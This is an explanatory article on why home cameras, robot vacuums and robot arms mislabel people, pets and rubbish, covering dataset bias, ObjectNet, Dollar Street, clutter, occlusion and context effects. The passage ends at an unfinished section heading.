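# Object recognition failures in cluttered homes: how vision systems confuse people, pets and rubbish

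## How a machine names what it sees, and what a home asks of it

Object recognition is the part of computer vision that names the things in a picture. Researchers developed it using large collections of photographs, and for a long time they measured progress by how often a program labelled a photograph correctly. Home security cameras now use it to tell an owner whether a person or a dog set off an alert, robot vacuums use it to steer round cables and socks, and some robots with arms use it to choose what to lift. These machines sometimes mislabel a crawling child as an animal, or a dog as a person. A camera's error usually produces a confusing message, but a robot's labels also help determine where it goes and what it touches.

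Narwal (2026) lists its Flow 2 robot vacuum as 95 mm tall, so the cameras sit at about ankle level. In a cluttered living room, a heap of laundry might fill the middle of the frame. A cat is asleep in the heap, with one ear and part of its back showing. A toddler sits half behind the sofa, with only an arm and a leg in view. Crumpled paper lies in front of the laundry, and a child's drawing of the cat leans against a table leg. An adult in the doorway would identify all of these at a glance.

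So much hiding is normal in untidy places. For *Toward Grounded Commonsense Reasoning* (2023), a study of robots that tidy up, participants photographed 70 real cluttered surfaces, and on average 68% of the objects in the wide shots had something in front of them. (Those were desks, tables and counters, 45 of them office desks. None was a floor.)

### From pixels to an alert or a movement

A camera frame is a grid of numbers. *Matching Multiple Perspectives for Efficient Representation Learning* (Pantazis and Salvaris, 2022) describes an experiment at iRobot, the company behind the Roomba vacuum, that used frames of 640 by 480 pixels. Robots took about ten frames a second while they cleaned hundreds of employees' homes. Each pixel in a colour image holds three values, so one frame contains 921,600 numbers, none of which labels an object such as a cat.

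In their set-up, a detector first drew boxes round likely objects in the frame. The program cut out each box and resized it to 112 by 112 pixels. A neural network then turned each crop into a much shorter list of numbers, called features. The network learns these features during training instead of having them written by hand. It adjusts its internal values until pictures of the same kind of thing produce similar lists. A feature may end up responding to an edge, a furry texture, or something nobody has a word for. A simple classifier then used the features to score each of twelve labels, including cables, socks, shoes, clothes and pet waste.

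Raw scores can be any size, so many systems squeeze them into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. The usual formula, softmax, gives label $k$ with raw score $s_k$ the value

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose a vacuum has only three labels, and the box around the laundry heap gets raw scores of 3 for clothes, 2 for cat and 1.5 for shoe. The formula turns these into 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. Engineers call each of these numbers a confidence, but the formula doesn't guarantee that labels with a confidence of 0.63 are right 63% of the time. It also can't produce "none of these" unless the designers add that as a label. Given crumpled paper, the system still divides a total of 1.0 among clothes, cat and shoe.

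The last step is to apply a threshold, the score above which the machine acts. If the program reports only labels above 0.5, it reports the heap as clothes and doesn't mention the cat. If it sends an alert whenever "cat" scores above 0.2, it alerts the owner to the cat, but probably also sends false alerts for woolly jumpers. Reporting something that is not there is called a false positive, and failing to report something that is there is called a miss. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false positives, so the best setting depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

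Two fractions keep count of them:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{correct reports}}{\text{real instances}} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct reports}}{\text{all reports}}$$

Suppose the cat crosses the room 50 times in a week and the camera sends 60 cat alerts, 45 of which each show a different crossing. Recall is 45 out of 50, or 90%, and precision is 45 out of 60, or 75%. If the system labels the toddler "cat", that mistake counts as both a false positive for cats and a miss for people, which lowers precision for cats and recall for people.

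In the iRobot data, a moving robot might meet the same object 3 to 20 times in one cleaning run, which gives it several chances to identify it. The repeated views help less than they seem to because they all come from ankle height, and a cat that looks like a folded towel from one side of a heap may well look like one from the other.

### Boxes, outlines and sentences

Classification gives one label to a whole image or to a cropped part of it. This works for a photograph of one cat in the middle of the frame, but a single label for a cluttered living room leaves out nearly everything in it. Detection finds each object, draws a box round it and labels the box. The box is only a rough outline, so one drawn round a cat asleep in a pile of laundry may contain mostly laundry. Segmentation labels every pixel, so it can trace the edge of the cat's ear against a towel, which matters a good deal when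 a robot has to choose where to close its gripper.

The models behind these tasks also differ in the labels they can assign. The older kind chooses from a closed label set, a fixed list of categories. According to Google's *How Nest cameras detect sound and motion*, the company's recent home cameras do all their analysis on the device and recognise people, animals and moving vehicles. Anything else that moves registers only as general motion, so the camera reports laundry sliding off a chair as motion and does not report crumpled paper lying on the floor.

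A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text, so its labels aren't limited to a fixed list. Google has been adding one, Gemini, to its cameras for paying subscribers. Where the old system reported "activity or animal detected", Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features* gives "dog barking and digging in garden" as an example of the new descriptions. According to Google's *Gemini for Home*, the small model on the camera still sends selected frames and data about them to Google's servers, where they are used in producing the descriptions. If the camera records no event for a toddler sitting still behind the sofa, Gemini won't produce a description.

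Robot vacuums are going the same way. Vacuum Wars' *How AI Works in Robot Vacuums* explains the common design to buyers. A compact network on the robot labels an obstacle as a sock, a shoe or a pet, and the label determines how the robot reacts. Narwal's Flow 2 adds a second stage, which sends images of anything the robot cannot identify on board to a vision-language model in the cloud. Narwal advertises the result as "unlimited object recognition". The hand-over is the weak point, because a cat that the on-board network labels "clothes" with high confidence does not count as unidentified, so the better model presumably never receives the image.

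When Vacuum Wars tested the Flow 2 in its studio, the robot avoided 20 of 24 obstacles but failed to avoid the other four, despite its "unlimited" recognition. A robot can steer round an object while misnaming it, so the result is weak evidence of how accurately the Flow 2 named what it saw.

A vision-language-action (VLA) model turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. When instructed to pick up rubbish, it may produce no label that anyone could check, so the first sign of a mistake may be the robot's arm moving towards a child's drawing. It is hard to establish which household robots in 2026 use such a model. WFTV, a Florida television station, reported that year on home robots that rely on "robotic foundation models", a looser term. Yanko Design's *Narwal Flow 2 at CES 2026* applies the term VLA to the Flow 2, while Narwal's own description says it has a vision-language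 model.

Not all robots with arms depend on the newest kind of model. At its launch, Roborock's Saros Z70, a vacuum with a mechanical arm, worked from a list of more than 100 objects and could learn up to 50 more (Fortune, 2025).

### What a wrong label does

The table shows three of the things on the living-room floor, each with a wrong name. The consequences it lists are based on how makers and reviewers describe these machines, not on accident records.

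| What is there | Label: person | Label: pet | Label: rubbish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person (the toddler) | Correct | Alerts: the owner reads "animal", or gets no message if animal alerts are off. Drives: keeps its distance. Picks up: leaves the child alone. | Alerts: no message about a person. Drives: passes too close, or tries to clean the spot. Picks up: reaches for a sleeve or a foot. |
| Pet (the cat) | Alerts: false report of a person. Drives: keeps its distance. Picks up: leaves the cat alone. | Correct | Alerts: no message about an animal. Drives: runs into fur or a tail. Picks up: closes the gripper on the cat. |
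| Rubbish (the paper) | Alerts: false report of a person. Drives: goes round and leaves the paper. Picks up: leaves it. | Alerts: false report of an animal. Drives: goes round and leaves the paper. Picks up: leaves it. | Correct |

Mixing up people and pets is mainly a problem for cameras. Google warns on its animal detection help page that its cameras may label a person who is crawling, or bending over to do housework, as an animal. They may also mistake a shadow for an animal, or miss a real animal altogether. A picture of a dog on a T-shirt can set off an alert, so a drawing against a table leg might too. Google words the alert cautiously, as "Activity or animal". Some owners complain of the opposite mistake, as Bea13 does in *My cameras detect my dogs as (Person)*, a post on Google's support forum. A single post is evidence that the error happens, but not of how often.

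Home cameras are also starting to do more than send alerts. Engadget's *Google updates Gemini for Home with AI-powered camera automations* reported in 2026 that owners can now have an event on camera start a routine in the house. A camera that mistakes a dog for a person could then switch on the lights.

Once the machine drives, it treats "person" and "pet" in much the same way, and the worst errors move to the right-hand column. The label can determine how much room the robot leaves around an object. Yanko Design lists the Flow 2's margins, apparently from Narwal, as 8 mm for a wall, 20 mm for a pet bowl and 70 mm for pet waste, so mistaking waste for part of the wall cuts the margin by almost nine-tenths. Excess caution causes a smaller problem. According to Tech Times' *AI in Smart Home?* (2026), the Roborock Saros 20 notes any area that a pet or person is blocking and returns when the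 space is clear. If it mistakes crumpled paper for a cat, the area may stay uncleaned because the paper won't move on its own.

A vacuum that misidentifies an object may still avoid hitting it, because many vacuums also have bump or depth sensors that detect obstacles without identifying them. A robot arm gets less protection from such sensors because it is meant to touch things. BGR's *5 Unexpected Features You Might Find On Your Robot Vacuum* describes how Roborock's arm lifts a stray sock or toy to a set place and can drop paper towels in a bin. The label also determines where the arm puts an object, so a drawing labelled "paper towel" would go in the bin.

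### A floor unlike the training photographs

Many of these mistakes come from distribution shift, which is any difference between the images a recognition system learns from and the images it later works on. If $x$ is an image and $y$ its correct label, the shift means that $P_{\text{train}}(x, y) \neq P_{\text{use}}(x, y)$. Suppose the vacuum's network learned "cat" from phone pictures of whole, awake cats, in good light and in the middle of the frame. In the living room, its camera captures only an ear and a patch of fur, from ankle height, in the shade of a towel, and few of the training pictures looked like that. One cause of such a gap is dataset bias, a regularity that comes from how someone gathered the pictures. These mistakes happen without anyone trying to fool the camera, unlike deliberate attacks, in which someone designs an object or a pattern to force a wrong label.

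Yoni Ben-Meshulam, who worked on Google's Nest home cameras, told Grippi (2021) in *Ask a Techspert* that a model made for Google Photos would not do well on them, because it was trained on pictures that were mostly centred and well lit. Images from a fixed camera can be blurred or badly lit, and sometimes show only a person's arm. His team gathered more suitable footage, then generated more in simulated rooms where they could move the furniture, lamps and camera, including 2.5 million synthetic cats. He said the finished camera could still mistake a child on all fours for an animal.

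Pantazis and Salvaris measured a similar effect. They compared features from networks trained only on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled web photographs, with features from networks trained further on the robots' own pictures, without using labels. The further training raised accuracy on household objects by 12% to 17%, and it helped most where labelled examples were scarce. Accuracy rose again when they used the robot's position to pair views of the same shoe or cable from different sides, and trained the network to give both views similar features. The comparison cannot separate the effects of camera height, lighting and blur, but it suggests that web photographs lack much of the information a robot vacuum needs to recognise household objects.

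Training on homes does not close the gap permanently, because each new home is different. Alper Canberk of Sunday Robotics, a company that builds household robots, told WFTV that many robots look capable in familiar places but struggle in a new home with a different layout. He asks whether a robot's model has learned something that transfers or is "simply exploiting familiarity". His team scanned rooms in more than 500 homes and collected over 10,000 hours of navigation data, and he says their model then performed better in unfamiliar homes. The report gives no success rates, and he was discussing navigation, such as finding the way to the dishwasher. Telling a cat from a towel is a separate problem, and a map of the house does not obviously help with it.

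## Curated photographs and the rooms they leave out

People mostly photograph things they want to show to someone, so they put the thing in the middle of the frame, turn it the right way up, find some light and move everything else out of the way. The large collections that researchers use for training come from pictures like these, because researchers usually build them by searching the web for each word in a list of English nouns and having people throw out the pictures that don't match. The collections unintentionally end up with few scenes like a teapot lying on its side under a bed, because hardly anyone uploads pictures of them.

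Habits like these produce dataset bias. If $y$ is an object's label and $b$ is something else about the picture, such as the room or the camera angle, a collection is biased when

$$P_{\text{collection}}(b \mid y) \neq P_{\text{world}}(b \mid y)$$

Suppose 95 of every 100 cat pictures in a collection show the cat's face, while a robot vacuum's camera captures the faces of only 30 of every 100 sleeping cats it passes. A network that relies on the face will find most cats in the collection but miss most cats on the floor. The usual test won't expose the problem, because researchers normally draw the test pictures from the same collection.

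Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, trace the bias to people's wish to share their pictures, since they rarely post ones with odd angles, bad light or half-hidden objects. In an interview about the work, Barbu and colleagues add that kitchen utensils in ImageNet typically appear in kitchens, and that models learn this. *OOWL500* (2021), which describes using drones to photograph objects from controlled angles, notes that dim, blurred or badly framed pictures are hard to collect from the web in large numbers. Some of the people paid to take awkward pictures for ObjectNet staged the objects on white backgrounds anyway, according to MIT News' *This object-recognition dataset stumped the world’s best computer vision models*.

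### ObjectNet

ObjectNet is a set of 50,000 test photographs designed to break these regularities. 5,982 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, took the pictures in their own homes for about 10 dollars an hour. For each picture, a phone app named an object in a few words. It almost never showed an example, because workers might then have looked for an object that resembled it. If a worker had the object, one animation showed a box with labelled faces turning from the object's usual position to the required one, and a second showed where to hold the phone. The worker then took the object to a given room, posed it and lined it up with the box on the screen.

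The conditions were chosen at random from four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom and bathroom), three viewpoints (from above, from the side and at 45 degrees) and 50 rotations, which makes 600 combinations. Workers could match a rotation to within about 20 degrees. They sent in 95,824 pictures, and Barbu and colleagues threw out about 48% of them. In 23% of the pictures, the worker had photographed a screen instead of a real object, and such pictures are very easy for models to recognise.

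Barbu and colleagues started ObjectNet with a list of 420 common household things. They removed objects that workers couldn't easily move, such as beds. They also left out people, to protect privacy, and other living things, because nobody could pose them safely. After they removed rare objects, 313 categories remained, including socks, blankets, paper and stuffed animals. ObjectNet therefore includes many of the things that clutter a living-room floor, but no people or pets.

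They then tested six well-known image classifiers (which they call detectors), from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet-5L (2018), all trained on ImageNet. ImageNet includes 113 of the 313 categories, so they compared accuracy on those 113 in both collections. Accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet, whether they counted only the first guess or any of the first five. The best score fell from 97% to between 50% and 55%, according to MIT News. ResNet-152, from 2016, was right on its first guess 29% of the time. It recognised 60% to 80% of plungers, safety pins and drills, but fewer than 5% of plates, pitchers and French presses. Newer networks did better than older ones on both collections, but the gap between the collections stayed about the same.

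### From a drop in accuracy to its cause

The drop alone doesn't show that the networks had learned the habits of web photographers. To get from one to the other, four more things have to be true:

1. ObjectNet's pictures are not simply too hard for anyone to recognise.
2. The networks' accuracy depends on the room, the rotation and the viewpoint.
3. No other difference between the collections, such as phone cameras or unfamiliar brands, explains most of the drop.
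4. Web photographs favour the conditions in which the networks do well.

Barbu and colleagues report a preliminary test in which seven people scored about 95%. They had to say which objects were present in the scene, which is easier than guessing the one object the photographer had in mind. Some labels are also wrong, and some objects are recognisable only after a careful look. The highest score that could fairly be expected may therefore be below 95%, though it's hard to believe it is as low as 55%.

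The evidence on room, rotation and viewpoint is weaker than it looks. For each category, Barbu and colleagues ranked the rooms from the one where ResNet-152 did best to the one where it did worst, and then averaged the ranked scores over all categories. They found gaps of 15 points between the best and worst rooms, 20 between rotations and 15 between viewpoints. The trouble is that ranking produces a gap even where none exists, because some room always comes out on top by luck. There are about 41 photographs per category in each room, so at 29% accuracy each room's score has a standard error of

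$$\sqrt{\frac{0.29 \times 0.71}{41}} \approx 0.07$$

On average, the best of four such scores will exceed the worst by about twice that. Chance alone would then produce a gap of perhaps 12 to 15 points between rooms, which is nearly the whole gap they found, and about 10 points between viewpoints. They describe no correction for this. They also report that accuracy mostly returns to ImageNet levels when they keep only the better-performing conditions, but that result has the same problem.

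*ObjectNet* breaks its own rule against training on its pictures to test whether the difficulty lies in something incidental, such as the look of phone pictures, which a few examples ought to fix. Retraining the last layer of ResNet-152 on eight ObjectNet pictures from each shared category raised its first-guess accuracy from 29% to 39%. Sixteen pictures per category raised it to 45%, and 64, about half the data, raised it to 50%. By comparison, eight pictures per category had added about 37 points on average across eleven other collections. *Spoken ObjectNet* (2021), a test of matching pictures to spoken descriptions, also attributes its lower scores to the controlled conditions and not only to the change of collection.

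Retraining recovered 21 points, an improvement MIT News described as slight. That is about half of what the networks had lost, so familiar examples can probably fix some of the difficulty. Retraining only the last layer leaves the network's features unchanged, and the small gain from the first few pictures suggests that those features were missing something. It doesn't show whether this involved rotation, background or crowded pictures.

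Barbu and colleagues rely on example pictures and earlier studies for their claim about what web photographs favour. Few people would dispute it, since most chairs in ImageNet are upright.

### One label for a crowded picture

Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that the ObjectNet test had changed two things at once. An ImageNet picture usually contains one object, seen close up, while many ObjectNet pictures show a room with several objects in it. A network that labels a banana picture "table" may have correctly recognised a table in the picture. It would then have failed to find the intended object, which is part of detection, a task it was not trained to do.

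He drew boxes round the labelled objects in all 18,574 pictures from the 113 shared categories and gave the networks only what was inside the boxes. Accuracy rose by 20 to 30 points over his own results for whole pictures. For bananas it rose from 26.88% to 70.3%. The gain over the published scores was only 10 to 15 points, because his whole-picture scores were lower than the published ones. He suspects the original test averaged over several altered copies of each picture, a common way to gain a little accuracy.

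If cropping recovers 10 to 15 of the lost 40 to 45 points, 25 to 35 remain missing. Even in the best case that Borji (2021) calculates in *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, where cropping adds 30 points to the published scores, at least 15 points are still missing. Like the people he criticises, he concludes that ObjectNet is much harder for these networks than ImageNet.

Crops may help only because the networks had trained on single objects. To check, he trained three copies of a smaller network on ten categories from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. One copy learned from whole images, one from images cropped to a box around the object, and one from objects cut out along their edges. He tested each copy on the kind of picture it had trained on, and they scored 66.9%, 78% and 80.3% respectively. Surroundings seem to make recognition harder even when a network is trained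 and tested on the same kind of picture, although the test had only 300 pictures.

Borji's objection weakens the case for dataset bias less than a reader might conclude from the numbers. Cropping a bedroom photograph down to a banana removes the other objects, but it also removes most of the bedroom. If the network had learned to expect bananas in kitchens, cropping would help for the reason Barbu and colleagues gave. The two explanations overlap, and neither experiment separates them. Barbu and colleagues describe the objects in the pictures as mostly centred and rarely hidden, while Borji found many partly covered by a hand. Neither side reports how many pictures are crowded.

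The cropped scores are closer to what a robot vacuum would get, since the iRobot system also cut out boxes before labelling them. But Borji knew what was in each picture when he drew his boxes, whereas a robot has to find each object itself before cropping it.

### What larger web collections changed

These scores are out of date, because more data, bigger networks and better training have since closed most of the gap. In 2019, Barbu and colleagues wrote that the gap showed no sign of closing and suggested that larger changes to the design of the networks might be needed. Boris Katz, one of the team, told MIT News that giving the networks more data was bringing diminishing returns.

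Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Encoder*, describe a family of models from Meta that learned from 5.4 billion web images and the text that accompanied them. One network turns an image $x$ into a list of features $f(x)$, and another turns a piece of text $t$ into a list $g(t)$ of the same length. Training pulls the lists for an image and its own text together and pushes mismatched pairs apart. To classify a picture, one gives the model the names of the categories, and it picks the name whose list points most nearly in the same direction:

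$$\hat{k} = \arg\max_k \frac{f(x) \cdot g(t_k)}{\lVert f(x) \rVert \, \lVert g(t_k) \rVert}$$

Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model isn't trained on the test's own categories. The table gives the percentage of pictures each model labelled correctly, with SigLIP 2, a similar model from Google, for comparison.

| Model | Size of image network (parameters) | ImageNet, 1,000 categories | ObjectNet, 113 shared categories | ObjectNet, all 313 categories |
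|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder, small | 0.1 billion | 78.4 | 71.9 | 58.3 |
| Perception Encoder, medium | 0.3 billion | 83.5 | 84.7 | 74.3 |
| Perception Encoder, large | 1.9 billion | 85.4 | 88.2 | 79.0 |
| SigLIP 2, largest tested | 1.1 billion | 85.0 | 88.0 | 78.1 |

The largest models do slightly better on ObjectNet's 113 categories than on ImageNet. The ImageNet score covers many more categories, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but the 40-point gap has clearly disappeared. Some of the improvement came from artificially varying the training pictures. Bolya and colleagues raised accuracy on ObjectNet by 2.4 points by cropping the pictures heavily at random, changing their brightness and colour, and flipping some of them left to right.

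The 88% score may overstate the accuracy to expect at home. It is probably slightly inflated because ObjectNet was one of six test sets that guided the choice of training recipe. The compact network inside a robot vacuum is also probably closer to the small model, which is still 16 points behind the large one on the shared categories and gets only 58.3% on all 313. ObjectNet's pictures contain few hidden objects, according to its makers, so a high score doesn't show that a model would recognise a toddler when only an arm and a leg are visible.

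### Pictures that a robot takes

ObjectNet's photographers had odd instructions, but they still aimed the camera at the object, which a robot moving around a room may not do. Loghmani, Caputo and Vincze (2017), in *Recognizing Objects In-the-wild*, measured how this affects accuracy. They spread about 30 objects at a time around an indoor space and had a wheeled robot patrol four fixed points, turning its camera at each one. They moved the objects between rounds and repeated the exercise in ten sessions, on different days and at different hours, to vary the light. This produced more than 6,000 frames with over 120,000 bounding boxes around 153 objects, three in each of 51 categories.

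The researchers also collected 50,547 web pictures of the same 51 categories. The best of their five networks, ResNet-50, was trained on ImageNet and then trained further on each collection.

| Further training on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Web pictures | Web pictures | 95.6% |
| Web pictures | Robot pictures | 38.8% |
| Robot pictures | Robot pictures | 54.0% |

Learning from the wrong kind of picture accounts for only about 15 points of the fall from 95.6% to 38.8%, since even a network trained on the robot's own pictures got only 54.0% (last row). Some of the other 42 points or so must come from the pictures themselves, in which objects are often tiny or partly hidden (clutter did less harm). But the robot collection also had only two objects per category for training, with the third held back for the test. A network trained on views of two coffee mugs from every side may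 still fail to identify a third. Variety between objects seems to matter a lot, because training on web pictures also beat training on an existing set of about the same size, taken under fixed conditions from a limited number of objects, which gave only 33.7% on the robot's pictures.

Changing the web pictures also helped here. Loghmani and colleagues resized them and pasted noisy rectangles over parts of them to imitate partly hidden objects, which raised ResNet-50's accuracy on the robot pictures from 38.8% to 44.1%. This is an old result with old networks, and a model like Perception Encoder would very likely do better today, but we can't tell from its ObjectNet score how much better it would do on tiny, dim or half-hidden objects.

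### Homes that the web rarely shows

Web photographs leave out some homes entirely, as well as some camera angles. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested six systems on Dollar Street, a set of photographs of household items from 264 homes in 54 countries. The set also records each family's monthly income, adjusted for local prices. Five of the systems were commercial services from Microsoft, Clarifai, Google, Amazon and IBM, and the sixth was a network trained on public data. The test used 117 of the set's categories, and human judges counted an answer as correct if any of a system's first five labels matched the item.

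All six systems did worse in poorer homes. Accuracy was about 10% lower for households living on less than 50 dollars a month than for those living on more than 3,500 dollars. It was roughly 15 to 20 points higher for items photographed in the United States than for items from Somalia or Burkina Faso. For one picture of soap, from a home in Nepal with 288 dollars a month, all six systems gave "food" as their first label, and Microsoft's also gave "cheese" and "bread". For soap in a British home with 1,890 dollars a month, the labels included "sink", "faucet" and "soap dispenser". Several of these labels describe the soap's surroundings, which help a system recognize soap only in homes where it is kept beside a sink.

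DeVries and colleagues point to two causes of the gap, both in how people build collections. They mapped where pictures in ImageNet, COCO and a third large collection, OpenImages, came from, using the location data attached to some of the photographs. Few came from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia relative to the population. Searching in English narrows the choice further. The same search on the photo site Flickr returned visibly different pictures in English and in Hindi. These observations don't show how much of the gap each cause produces. The human judges were also all in the United States, and may have been less sure what some of the items were.

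Part of the gap comes from how items are labelled. Dollar Street sometimes labels an item by what people use it for, so "refrigerator" may mean pots for keeping things cool. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) gives the example of a straw mat labelled "bed". A system that answers "mat" has identified the object correctly but missed its function. The project therefore relabels each picture with both the item's function and its ordinary name. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) examines visual differences. Its annotators compared 14,000 Dollar Street pictures with three typical pictures of the same category and recorded differences such as pose, size, style or a hidden part. Researchers can use labels like these to check which differences are associated with errors.

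A robot vacuum that labels a sleeping mat as an ordinary floor mat may try to drive over somebody's bed.

Larger web collections have helped less on Dollar Street than on ObjectNet. The large Perception Encoder scored 62.3% on 58 Dollar Street categories, 10 points more than the small one. The same increase in size added 16 points on ObjectNet's shared categories. Bolya and colleagues give a single figure for all homes, which doesn't show whether the difference between rich and poor homes has narrowed. Some of the 38% of answers marked wrong may also come from labels such as "bed" for a straw mat.

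### Data from homes

The obvious remedy is to gather the data where the machine will work. Gupta, Murali and colleagues (2018) did this for grasping in *Robot Learning in Homes*. Their robots cost less than 3,000 dollars each and had a small arm on a wheeled base, with a camera a metre above the floor. The team scattered objects in six homes, and the robots tried to pick them up about 28,000 times. Each attempt produced its own label, because the gripper either held something afterwards or didn't.

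The price of cheap robots was unreliable data. An arm might aim at one spot and close on another, so that the record of success or failure belonged to the wrong part of the picture. Gupta and colleagues dealt with this by considering nine small patches of the picture, the intended one and eight neighbours. If $g$ is a successful grasp, $I$ the intended patch, $\theta$ the angle of the gripper, $z_j$ one of the nine patches and $R$ what they knew about the scene and the particular robot, then

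$$P(g \mid I, \theta, R) = \sum_{j=1}^{9} P(g \mid z_j, \theta, R)\, P(z_j \mid R)$$

One network estimates how likely a grasp at each patch is to work, and another estimates where this robot's arm probably went. Training adjusts the two together.

They then took a robot to three Airbnb homes it had never been in, with 20 new objects in four positions each, for a total of 80 attempts per home.

| Training data | Home 1 | Home 2 | Home 3 | All |
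|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six homes, cheap robots | 58.75% | 57.5% | 70.0% | 62.08% |
| Laboratory, Baxter robot | 31.25% | 11.25% | 12.5% | 18.33% |
| DexNet, an existing grasping system | 38.75% | 26.25% | 21.25% | 28.75% |

The laboratory data came from a different and more accurate robot, so the comparison mixes the effect of the room with the effect of the arm. In a smaller test that separates the two, Gupta and colleagues also trained a model on data from the same cheap arm in a laboratory, and asked each model to predict whether recorded grasps from homes had succeeded. The model trained on laboratory data was right 56.1% of the time and the one trained on home data 73.0%, so the room mattered even when the arm was the same. DexNet was also at a disadvantage because it depends on depth images, which daylight in the homes made noisy.

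The model trained on data from homes also worked in the laboratory, where it succeeded 77.5% of the time on an industrial arm with new objects. A model trained on the same data without the correction for inaccurate arms succeeded 56.25% of the time.

Training on data from six homes more than tripled the robot's success rate in three others, a large gain from so little variety. The robot still failed in nearly four attempts out of ten, and three rented homes are a small sample. It also didn't learn to identify objects, because Gupta and colleagues kept only the positions of the detector's boxes and discarded the labels. A robot trained this way could get better at picking up crumpled paper in an unfamiliar house, but it would be just as likely to pick up the child's drawing.

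## Clutter, hidden parts and misleading surroundings

A network trained on thousands of real living rooms could still miss a cat in the laundry for any of three reasons. It might confuse the cat with the towels around it because of clutter (many objects so close together that they touch, overlap or compete for attention). A towel might cover the cat's face, which is called occlusion. Or the network might rely on a context cue (information from an object's surroundings) and mistake the cat for clothes, because it has learned that soft lumps on a laundry pile are nearly always clothes.

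An untidy room usually has all three problems at once, so people tend to blame clutter for every mistake, but each problem needs a different remedy. Editing the neighbouring towels out of the picture would remove the clutter but leave the cat's face hidden. Lifting the towel covering the cat's face would reveal it. Training on more pictures of cats asleep in laundry would weaken the system's association between laundry piles and clothes, but the face would still be hidden.

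### How each one leads to a wrong label

Clutter does much of its damage inside the box. Many networks finish by averaging their features over every position in the crop, and ResNet-18, which Pantazis and Salvaris used on iRobot's pictures, is one of them. Suppose the cat fills a fraction $a$ of its box and laundry fills the rest. A linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, then gives label $k$ the score

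$$s_k = a\, s_k^{\text{cat}} + (1-a)\, s_k^{\text{laundry}}$$

where $s_k^{\text{cat}}$ and $s_k^{\text{laundry}}$ are the scores the two regions would get on their own. Say the cat region alone would score 6 for "cat" and 0 for "clothes", and the laundry alone 0 for "cat" and 4 for "clothes". If the cat fills 30% of the box, the totals are 1.8 for "cat" and 2.8 for "clothes", and with only those two labels softmax gives "clothes" a confidence of 0.73. The cat would have to fill more than 40% of the box to win. Real networks are messier than this, because each feature also draws on pixels some way off, so even the features at the cat's ear contain some towel.

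Detectors have a further problem with crowded scenes. A typical detector proposes many boxes for each object, then keeps the highest-scoring one and deletes any others that overlap it too much, on the assumption that they are duplicates. Engineers call this step non-maximum suppression. They usually measure the overlap of boxes $A$ and $B$ as the area the boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

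$$\text{IoU}(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose a second cat curls up against the first, and each has a box 200 pixels wide and 150 high, with one box shifted 50 pixels to the side. The boxes share 22,500 pixels and together cover 37,500, so their overlap is 0.6. If the program deletes one of any two boxes that overlap by more than 0.5, it reports only one cat. Some programs compare only boxes with the same label, so they keep a cat's box when it lies inside a box labelled laundry, but they still delete the second cat's. Some newer detectors learn to produce one box per object and skip the deletion step.

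Clutter can still cause errors when a vision system draws outlines instead of boxes. Vo, Hanyu and colleagues (2025), in *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding*, built a robot system that outlines every object on a table before it acts. They report that the outlining program can merge objects that stand very close together, and that an outline may include both the target and an object partly hiding it.

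Occlusion removes information from the picture, and later processing can only estimate what was there. The harm depends on which part is missing. A towel over the cat's back half leaves its face in view, which is enough to identify it. A smaller towel over the face leaves a patch of grey fur that could be a fleece. According to UW News, robots lack what psychologists call object unity, people's ability to identify things they can see only in part. THOR, a method from Ashis Banerjee's team at the University of Washington, builds a three-dimensional shape from the visible part of an object and compares it with a library of stored shapes. It needs pictures only of single objects, not of cluttered rooms. It works best on objects with regular shapes, such as mugs and pitchers. Soft objects, including the cat and everything else in the living-room pile, are harder because their shape can change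 between pictures.

The effect of surroundings is easiest to see as betting odds. If $v$ is the visible part of the object and $c$ is everything around it, then

$$\frac{P(\text{cat} \mid v, c)}{P(\text{clothes} \mid v, c)} = \frac{P(v \mid \text{cat})}{P(v \mid \text{clothes})} \times \frac{P(\text{cat} \mid c)}{P(\text{clothes} \mid c)}$$

provided that cats and clothes look the same wherever they are. Networks don't carry out this calculation explicitly, but training pushes them towards a similar trade-off. Suppose the training pictures contain 50 garments for every cat on a laundry pile. A visible face might be 1,000 times likelier to come from a cat than from a garment, which gives odds of 20 to 1 for "cat". An ear tip and some fur might be only five times likelier, which gives odds of 10 to 1 for "clothes". The laundry pile was there in both cases, but it decided the label only once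 the face was out of sight.

### An elephant in the living room

Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, tested how adding one object to a picture affects a detector's output. They cut an elephant out of a photograph along its outline and pasted it into a picture of a living room. The picture came from COCO, the dataset used to train the detector, so the room was not unusual. They moved the elephant around the room and compared the detector's output at each position with its output for the original picture. In a more general version of the test, they transplanted random objects between random pairs of pictures and moved them in steps of 10 pixels.

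In many positions, the detector didn't report the elephant at all. According to Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Confronts the Elephant in the Room*, it also began to label a chair as a couch and the elephant as a chair, and it stopped reporting other objects it had found before. Rosenfeld and colleagues saw the same kinds of failure in less accurate detectors.

Everything outside the elephant's outline stayed the same from one picture to the next. If the label changes on a chair that the elephant doesn't cover, occlusion can't be the cause. The remaining explanations are clutter and context, which are hard to separate in this experiment because an elephant beside a chair adds elephant features to the chair's surroundings and makes the room a less likely place for chairs.

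The detector may have been reacting to the pasting itself, since a cut-out elephant has hard edges and the wrong lighting, unlike a real pet. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) partly addresses this objection by using a generative model to add objects to photographs of roads. Grounding DINO, which detects objects that match a text description, still missed many of them. When the added object was always a robot, the misses clustered in particular parts of the picture, so position seems to have mattered more than what the object was. The study used roads rather than homes, and a generated robot can have flaws of its own, but detectors newer than those of 2018 evidently still have the problem.

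### Swapping the background

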